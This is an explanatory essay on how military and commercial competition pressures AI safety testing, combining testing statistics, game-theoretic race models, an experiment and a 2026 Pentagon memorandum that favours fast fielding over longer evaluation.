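# How military and commercial competition affects AI safety testing, and what states can do about it

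## What safety testing is for, and how competition can squeeze it

Test and evaluation (T&E) means the trials and analysis that show whether a system works, how it fails, and whether it is fit for use. Armed forces test weapons this way, and AI companies test their models before release. Testing takes time, so a state or company that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to do less of it. AI policy researchers disagree about how strong that reason is and what governments can do about it.

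Suppose an air-defence commander has a new AI system that sorts radar tracks into threats and harmless traffic. It did well in the maker's trials and in three weeks of tests on a range. Her testers want eight more months to try it in snow, against jamming, and with ordinary crews instead of engineers. Her intelligence staff think the other side will have something similar by spring. If they are right, waiting will leave her crews slower than the enemy's. But if she fields the system now, some of its failures will turn up in service, and it might mistake an airliner for a threat. She could choose to field it early even if she cares a good deal about safety.

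The American armed forces face a version of this choice. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that these forces used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, inside a targeting platform called Maven during their 2026 campaign against Iran. They write that Claude helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt the most capable new models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry favour faster adoption but doubt that the department can evaluate what it deploys on that schedule.

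China is the rival most often mentioned. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, writes that America's military edge may depend on how fast it builds and fields new technology. Steckler also recommends that the Pentagon modernize its testing rather than eliminate it.

### The stages of testing

Developers test a system first, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The Pentagon calls this developmental testing. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends having operators work alongside developers early in a program, because design changes cost more the later they come.

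Operational testing is meant to show whether the people who will use a system can make it work where they will use it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". A tired crew working at night may be unable to operate a system that its designers can keep running in a hangar.

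Congress built independence into this stage. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees it and reports to Congress. The director needs Senate confirmation, is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and can take a concern directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. On major programs, the U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from conducting the test, except where the Pentagon plans for them to help run or maintain the system in combat. Independence matters because a company waiting for a production order, or an official who has promised the product by a certain date, is a poor judge of that product.

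A radar classifier has one job, so testers can define good performance in advance. They have no such definition for the models of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing done before these models are released, can therefore only sample what a model can do (such as help with a cyberattack), how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them.

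Safety tests sample a model's behavior only roughly. Scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that models' measured safety also differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so a model that looks safe on multiple-choice questions may look worse when it answers freely. A pass on such an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on a good operational test of a single-purpose weapon. People can use this weakness to argue for more testing or, if they are in a hurry, for not waiting.

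Testing also shows crews when they can trust a model. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it in the field. By that argument, cutting a month of testing can lose more than a month of useful service.

### Why machine learning needs more of it

Some AI is a set of rules that a programmer wrote down. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this kind "just software" for testing purposes, and standard methods apply. A machine learning model instead learns its procedure from a large number of examples and stores it in millions or billions of numerical parameters that have no plain meaning individually. Testers cannot read the logic, so they have to infer it from trials. Because small changes in input can change the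 output, a successful trial does not guarantee success in a similar case.

Machine-learning systems are least reliable in conditions that their training examples did not cover. Armed forces often meet such conditions, and they have hardly any training examples for some of the most serious ones. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre cite early warning of nuclear attack as one such case in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). A system can outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change.

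Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers keep an independent set of test cases that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. The set must include cases unlike those in training. A developer who has seen the test cases can train the model to pass them, which makes the score a poor guide to how the model will perform in the field.

Rare failures raise the cost further. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Say the testers want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They need enough trials that a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

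0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Under the "rule of three", after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of uneventful operations as proof that a technique is safe.

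Three thousand trials are enough only if none of them fails. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and lowering the target from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises it to about 30,000. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Schedulers should therefore expect to need more testing after the first attempt.

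The time and materials this takes depend on the trial. For a classifier that runs on recorded images, 3,000 trials may take an afternoon, but some tests use up the thing being tested. *Sample size required for no failures*, a page in the manual for the statistics package reliability, gives the example of a batch of LEDs that spend most of their working life in the test, so the maker cannot test them all. The problem is worse for interceptor missiles, so testers simulate most of the runs and then have to show that the simulation resembles the world. The sample-size calculation cannot help with that, since 3,000 runs without a failure in clear weather leave the failure rate in snow unknown.

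When a developer updates a model, the new version has its own failure rate. Earlier trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one, which is hard to know for machine learning without testing. The Department of Defense says the fast pace of such changes is one reason test teams struggle to generalize from particular results. Performance can also decline without an update, as conditions in the field become less like the training data. Under the department's 2024 manual, program managers therefore set criteria for when a fielded system must undergo more testing.

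If a unit received a new model every month under the 30-day rule and wanted the 1-in-1,000 assurance for each, it would have to run about 100 representative trials every day. A more basic gap for general-purpose models is that the Pentagon's 2024 manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The manual leaves generative AI for a later version, once test procedures have matured. The January 2026 strategy set a one-month deadline for these same systems.

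### How a rival changes the choice

Horowitz and Scharre set out the standard military version of this problem in 2021. Armed forces do not want to fall behind, so competitive pressure could lead states to take shortcuts in testing to field AI before their adversaries. A military that is unsure how reliable its own system is may rush it into service because it believes others are rushing theirs, and Horowitz and Scharre concede that this would not be unreasonable. The fear can be self-fulfilling, with countries deploying insufficiently tested systems only because they expect others to deploy first. The two scholars compare this to Thomas Schelling's gunslingers, each of whom has a reason to draw because the other might.

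They describe this as a product of the security dilemma, a term from international relations for when one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less secure, so they respond in kind. In the usual example, a state buys tanks to guard its border, and its neighbour, which cannot tell whether the tanks are for defence or invasion, buys tanks as well.

Outsiders rarely see safety testing, so a rival can mistake a cut in testing for technical progress. Suppose state A drops six months of trials. Analysts in state B see the system enter service six months earlier than they had predicted. Unaware of the missing trials, they may conclude that A's engineers are further ahead than is really the case. B then trims its own trials to catch up. A's analysts see B speeding up and take this as proof that A was right to hurry. Both states now have less reliable systems than they planned, and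 neither has gained much time on the other.

When this continues, it becomes a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor puts less effort into safety because it expects the others to do the same. This differs from an arms race because the number of weapons and the money spent on them may hardly change while less care goes into each one. Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, and in 2021 they judged military spending on AI to be fairly modest. Since the 2010s, game theorists have worked out formal conditions under which rivals would cut safety in this way.

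Horowitz and Scharre's historical examples support the argument unevenly. The commercial ones fit best, since pressure to beat others to market appears to have added to accident risk in self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. On poison gas in the First World War, the two say only that competition may have sped up its introduction. During the Second World War, Germany spent money on jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which proved mature until after 1945. That is an example of betting on immature technology, and offers little evidence about skipped tests. Horowitz and Scharre also note an opposing pressure, since armed services want weapons that work and have offices responsible for making sure they do. Still, they suspect that safety comes second when the risk of accidents competes with the risk of falling behind, and that the pressure peaks just before and during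 wars. In 2021 this mechanism was plausible and some cases suggested it, but nobody had measured its strength.

### What states might do

Horowitz and Scharre considered remedies called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are steps such as notification or information-sharing that lower the risk of unintended conflict without limiting weapons. Under arms control, by contrast, states give up weapons or certain uses of them. The idea of CBMs took shape in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that war might come but wanted to make sure it would not start by accident. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, they agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline between their leaders, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies.

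The later record is mixed. China and India had several such measures for their disputed border and still fought there in 2020. However, both sides generally kept to earlier agreements and avoided using firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

For the particular problem of rushed testing, Horowitz and Scharre listed four options:

- National leaders could say in public that military AI needs strong testing, which would carry more weight if they also paid for it.
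- States could publish how they test military AI while keeping the abilities of particular systems secret, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons without releasing the reviews.
- States could promote international standards for what counts as effective testing, though nobody could enforce them or verify that others kept to them.
- Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety research, on the model of the American and Soviet crews who met in orbit in the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975.

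Horowitz and Scharre offered these measures as "preliminary concepts" for others to examine and said that they were not advocating any of them. One of their reservations applies to nearly all of the measures. If a measure succeeds in getting an adversary to test properly, the adversary's weapons will work better. A state would have to decide whether to fear a rival's reliable systems more than its unreliable ones, and Horowitz and Scharre left that question open.

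People who follow this reasoning still disagree about the danger. Some hold that competition does drive out testing, and that rivals will keep cutting it until something restrains all of them. Others think delay is the greater danger, because an armed force that is still testing when war starts has to fight with older equipment. Still others think the danger is overstated, since commanders and customers have strong reasons of their own to avoid products that fail. Much of the disagreement is about the safety-performance tradeoff, meaning how much speed or capability a competitor gives up for each added unit of safety. People also disagree about how close the rival is, how much a competitor loses by coming second, and who bears the harm when a poorly tested system fails. An owner who bears most of that harm has good reason to test without prompting.

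## The case that competition drives out testing

Competition can drive out testing even when no one is reckless. Two states that understand the technology, dislike risk and would prefer that everyone tested fully may still each cut their trials, because the winner takes most of the gain while everyone shares the harm. Testing fully also gives a state only partial protection, since a rival's untested system can still do damage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from inside OpenAI, made this argument about AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

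Cautious people can persuade themselves to accept a risk when they fear a rival. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of such a disaster. But after some calculation, he was willing to go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million. Polborn (2025), who retells the episode in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the physicists' real uncertainty was whether they had picked the right model.

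### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the argument as a mathematical model, which later researchers have extended. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but said the model could apply to other technologies where coming first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety reduces its progress by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its system, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

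If a rival builds a working system, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival's win. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap *g* and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can undercut the leader, but to make up the gap it has to drop its own safety to just below *s* − *g*, and winning at that level is worth just under *s* − *g*. The laggard therefore stays back as long as

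(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *g*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the laggard, so it chooses a safety level of *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. The engineers' skill is the same in all three cases. The leader tests more as enmity falls because the laggard has less reason to overtake it.

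If the leader is more careful at an enmity of 0.5, and picks a safety level of 0.8 instead of the formula's 0.6, the laggard can win by cutting its own safety level to almost 0.5. It does so because its expected payoff is then almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it lets the leader win. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to about 50%, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to about 0.25. A leader that worked this out would have a good reason to test less, even if it cared only about safety.

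The leader's dilemma is mildest when capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does. Armstrong and colleagues represent this with a high *µ*, which makes large gaps between teams more likely. When *µ* is close to zero, capability hardly affects who wins, and the only stable outcome is for every team to take no precautions.

### What rivals know about each other

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew how the race stood. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make the race more dangerous. They compared races in which nobody knows any team's capability (including their own), races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

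| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability up to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability up to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning if both teams choose the same level of safety. Going below its rival's level would improve its odds slightly but make its own victory more dangerous, and with these numbers the gain is not worth the added risk. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak. But the more capable team still wins, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts safety if it sees a rival close behind. Close races between strong teams are common enough to make public knowledge the most dangerous case in the first row. In the second row, weak teams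 are more common and enmity is lower, so private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge.

These results depend on an assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. In their version the chance of winning depends on a state's lead in performance and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

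chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62% of the time if *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is 5, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result matches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are more dangerous in most settings, because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more.

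Luck also changes the effect of information. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or that they are close and cut it sharply. In the researchers' main example, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below about 6, making public knowledge safer, and the second is stronger above that, making private knowledge safer. Not knowing one's own capability remained at least as safe as knowing it, though hardly any real government is that ignorant. These results concern what rivals know about capability, which a state can keep secret while still publishing how it tests.

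Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model's account of a state that wrongly thinks it is behind, but it shows fast production and offers little evidence about skipped tests.

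They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's trials can also go wrong, each state's own precautions protect it less, so both invest less in safety. This may be closer to a real weapons race, in which both sides test and field equipment for years before there is a clear winner.

### When laggards gamble and when they give up

In the two-team race above, a wider gap always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a less comfortable result with a model in which two states choose when to deploy a technology. In each period, a state can deploy it or wait and learn more. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which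 would hurt both sides. A state that waits long enough learns enough to use the technology safely, unless its rival ends the race first.

In this model, a laggard gambles when it badly wants to stop the leader from winning and its less advanced technology has a fair chance of working. Otherwise it waits. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept that they have lost, and those running neck and neck do not want to be caught cheating. Those somewhat behind know they can still win only by cutting a corner.

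Whether a laggard makes the race safer by catching up depends on how it was behaving before. Catching up reduces the danger if the laggard was gambling, because it can then reach the same performance with a version it understands better, but increases the danger if the laggard had given up, because it rejoins the contest. A gambling laggard can also make the leader hurry, since the leader may want to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Greater enmity did not lower the risk in any of the cases Stafford and colleagues examined. They point out that Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch an American weapons program, while Russia might.

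Their most awkward result is that safety research can make disaster more likely. If engineers make a powerful technology somewhat safer, states that were too frightened to use it may start doing so. In the draft's example, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. When the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state does. They use only a weaker version, and only if the laggard catches up, so the overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If researchers reduce the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16%, both states deploy it at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even if researchers cut the risk to just above 5%, the race would be slightly more dangerous than before their work.

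Economists call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the riskiest version, in which case improving it only makes it safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial improvement until it is large enough to outweigh the extra use it encourages, or try to make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful.

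The leader could also offer a laggard benefits for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose a benefit by breaking it.

### Whether more rivals make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams to a race usually raises the danger. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, adding teams lowers the chance that the winner is one of the weak teams that take risks.

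Polborn found that two is the worst number of competing developers. In his model, each developer decides how much to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make it stronger in the contest, but if any developer goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the least restrained developer affects that risk, so any stricter developer gives up strength without making the world safer and would do better to loosen its restraints to match. In equilibrium, all the developers choose the same level of restraint, even if some care much more about safety than others. The developer that most wants to win determines how safe that level can be.

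In Polborn's example, the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize. If a stronger technology gives only a moderate advantage, two rivals run about a 7% risk of catastrophe, and five rivals run about 4.5%. If strength counts for ten times as much in the contest, the figures are about 42% and 32%. These are the safest outcomes the rivals could sustain. Complete recklessness by everyone is also stable in this model, because no rival could reduce the risk by holding back alone.

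In this model, adding rivals to an existing competition improves safety because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat all of them, while a catastrophe is equally bad for each player no matter how many others it harms. This result holds only if players do not value the prize more than they fear the catastrophe. A lone developer would still be safer than any group, so the model does not support the idea that competition itself improves safety.

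A year later, Polborn came to a different conclusion about firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. In the earlier model, an extra rival mostly makes a small advantage less useful, while in the later one it divides a fixed pool of resources among more companies. A policymaker deciding whether to break up or merge AI companies would need to know which model describes the industry better.

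Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer could each help in some of these markets.

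The United States and China have sped up their investment in AGI while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic. Standard investment theory, however, predicts that investors facing great uncertainty will wait, because waiting keeps options open. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains the speedup as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

### When rules help and when they only slow things down

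If competitors cut safety against their common interest, a rule that binds them all could leave them all better off. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out when this is true. In their model, developers race over a number of rounds and play safe or unsafe in each one. Playing safe costs money and moves a developer forward at a speed of 1. Playing unsafe is free and moves it forward faster, say at 1.5. Developers earn a little each round, and whoever finishes first collects a large prize. An unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, with a probability that depends on how often it ignored safety. It may also be found out in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

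The researchers simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best. Some always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did last.

Suppose the prize is so large and close that the small earnings hardly matter, and a developer who always plays unsafe has a 60% chance of disaster. Payoffs are in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their winnings only 40% of the time, so they get 0.3 each. If only one plays unsafe, that developer gets 0.6 and the safe one gets nothing. Each developer does better by playing unsafe whatever the other does, so both get 0.3 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both played safe.

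By the same arithmetic, the problem arises only when the chance of disaster is between two thresholds. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the chance is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the unsafe speed, but developers move towards safety without a rule only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At an unsafe speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

- Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that developers play safe anyway, and a rule changes nothing.
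- Between 0.33 and 0.78, they play unsafe although all of them would gain from playing safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, and a rule helps here.
- Below 0.33, they play unsafe and do better for it on average, so a rule only slows them down.

The average in the last of these results covers only the developers in the race, but a poorly tested targeting system mostly endangers other people. Counting their losses would lower the level of risk at which a rule becomes worthwhile.

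Neither threshold depends on the chance of being caught, because a developer who is caught loses only one round's earnings, which are tiny compared with the prize. A regulator would have to threaten the prize itself to change behaviour in such a race, for example by keeping an untested product off the market.

When the prize is very distant, the earnings in each round matter most and developers can become too careful. In this model, with a 20% chance of disaster and an even chance of being found out in each round, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe ones would each average 1.2. But a lone unsafe developer among safe ones averages 0.96, so no developer wants to be the first to change. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. They warn against regulating before anyone knows how soon the prize will arrive.

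Some developers have far more rivals and partners than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on different networks. Arranging developers in a regular grid made almost no difference. In networks where a few developers had many connections, unsafe play was much less common and regulation was needed much less often. A regulator might influence the whole field by concentrating on those developers.

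### People playing the race

All of these results come from imaginary players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a version of the game online. Of the 471 participants they recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the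 race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Expected earnings from choosing unsafe depended heavily on the cap. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe would each expect about 61 under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Even under the 90% cap, a player whose rival never chose unsafe had an incentive to do so once. That player would win the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 units.

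Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to play safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

The researchers added the group with the 10% cap later, after early results led them to revise their model. Its members chose the unsafe option about 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other groups in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for other factors. People may respond to the size of a risk, but rather weakly, since the expected loss varied enormously across the range tested.

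The researchers found support for the race argument in exploratory analysis, after their predictions had failed. Participants tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice. In a simple version of the regression, the odds that a participant played unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Participants who began by playing unsafe were also somewhat more likely to keep doing so.

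This copying looks weaker in the researchers' preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others. Its estimate is less than half the corresponding one in the main regressions and just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying could therefore be the result of similar people being paired together.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to play unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect barely reached significance in one version of the full regression (*p* = 0.048) and did not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe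 again.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell from the results how much risk the same people would have taken alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the theoretical argument for a race to the bottom, people are careless in large part because others share the harm.

### From games to governments and firms

Every model here assumes that safety requires giving up some speed or strength. The models can show what follows from that assumption, but not whether it is true. It is probably false for some testing, because finding faults early saves redesign and crews work around systems they distrust. If enough testing adds at least as much speed or strength as it takes away, a state could face a bitter enemy close behind it and still have no reason to cut testing.

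No one has measured the quantities that determine the models' results. There is no scale for deciding whether American enmity towards China is 0.5 or 0.9, so an analyst can't apply the formula that safety equals the gap divided by enmity. The dilemma zone of Han and colleagues runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster, and a tester could not say whether a new radar classifier falls below, inside or above it. The direction of an effect is easier to trust when models built on different assumptions all produce it. In these models, greater enmity never makes a race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. Their results differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, whether rivals should know each other's capabilities, and how many rivals is worst.

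The players in the models and the experiment are also much simpler than a government or a company. In the models, a single decision-maker chooses the safety level. In the experiment, participants had two minutes to decide and no colleague who could stop them. A Pentagon officer who wants a system quickly has to deal with DOT&E, the department's operational testing office. A company has customers, insurers and courts to consider, and may have staff who would resign. Any of these could resist a race that leaders felt they had to run. But people inside an organization could also make a race worse. A manager whose promotion depends on meeting a deadline may cut testing even when the country has no need to hurry.

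Most of the models also end when somebody wins. Military competition seldom ends that way, because armed forces update their systems for decades and a rival who fields something similar a few months later is still a threat. Without a decisive prize, the pressure looks more like the long race modelled by Han and colleagues, in which developers often take precautions voluntarily. But leaders who believe that such a prize is close may race for it even if they are wrong.

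## The case that delay is the greater danger

The Pentagon's current leaders believe that the United States is in a race and has to move faster. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, set out this view in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and tells officials that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. If he means it in that sense, he is telling officials to field a system that sometimes does the wrong thing rather than wait.

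### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth ordered the department to eliminate "blockers". His list includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring, data sharing and the security approvals software needs to run on a military network. This could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the official account by Lopez, reports that in a speech at SpaceX three days later Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" and said the department was blowing them up.

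The memorandum also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Much of the Pentagon's testing procedure is in its own manuals, so the board could waive it, but not the operational testing that Congress requires of major weapons programs or the AI provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen of those provisions, many meant to speed adoption and others requiring standards. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls, meaning safeguards to replace those waived.

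New commercial models must be in use within 30 days of release. This rule is also a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that cannot meet it may lose the contract. Seven leading projects must report their deployment speed every month. They range from GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for three million staff, to AI agents that help manage battles from planning to strike. Officials will decide future funding mainly by how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The memorandum sets no measure of how often a system fails, although a good measure of mission impact might pick up some failures. The law firm Holland & Knight says in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for the defence industry, that contractors should expect less time for testing.

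### Why waiting can cost more than a faulty system

In a war, delay gets people killed. Suppose enemy drones kill four soldiers a month in one sector, and a new AI-guided gun would prevent half of those deaths. Six more months of trials would then mean 12 deaths that the gun would have prevented. If there is a 20% chance that the gun has a hidden fault that would kill ten people before crews withdrew it, fielding it now would cause two deaths on average, so even a tester who cares only about safety should want it in service.

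The answer changes if the worst failure is bigger. If the fault has a 5% chance of bringing down an airliner carrying 300 people, the expected loss is 15 lives, enough to justify the trials. The answer also changes in peacetime. If the chance of war during those six months is 5%, waiting would lead to at most 0.6 deaths on average, while airliners would still be flying past the gun.

Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". That condition soon became real for some systems, when American forces fought Iran in 2026. But the instruction covers every AI system in the department, including those needed only in a larger war.

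Supporters of speed also argue that use in the field reveals faults that test ranges miss. Range staff can test only the kinds of jamming they have thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Hegseth therefore wants units to receive AI tools early, report problems "within days not years" and get updates faster than the enemy can adapt. On this reading, he would replace one long trial before fielding with many short ones after it.

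In a September 2026 speech, Hegseth said the lesson of the war in Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Both armies have kept changing their drones to get around jamming, for instance by steering them through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. A careful test report on last year's radio link would not have helped them much. This is good evidence that an army must be able to change its equipment quickly, but weaker evidence for fielding AI weapons with less testing, because when a small drone fails, its unit usually loses only one cheap drone, and a human pilot has usually chosen the target.

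*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a smaller example, the U.S. Navy's Task Force 59. Since 2021 it has sent commercial unmanned boats to sea with AI that picks out unusual activity. The task force deliberately bypassed the normal purchasing rules, and Courtney, a naval officer, credits it with greatly shortening the time it takes to get from a need at sea to a technical solution. The boats were used to keep watch, so someone could take a second look if the AI flagged an innocent fishing vessel.

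Another complaint is that the Pentagon's testing procedures suit hardware better than software. Testers traditionally start after officials have settled the requirements and much of the design, and the main operational test uses the first small batch from the production line. Software has no production line, and if developers update a program every week, the results of an eight-month trial apply to a version they have since replaced about 35 times.

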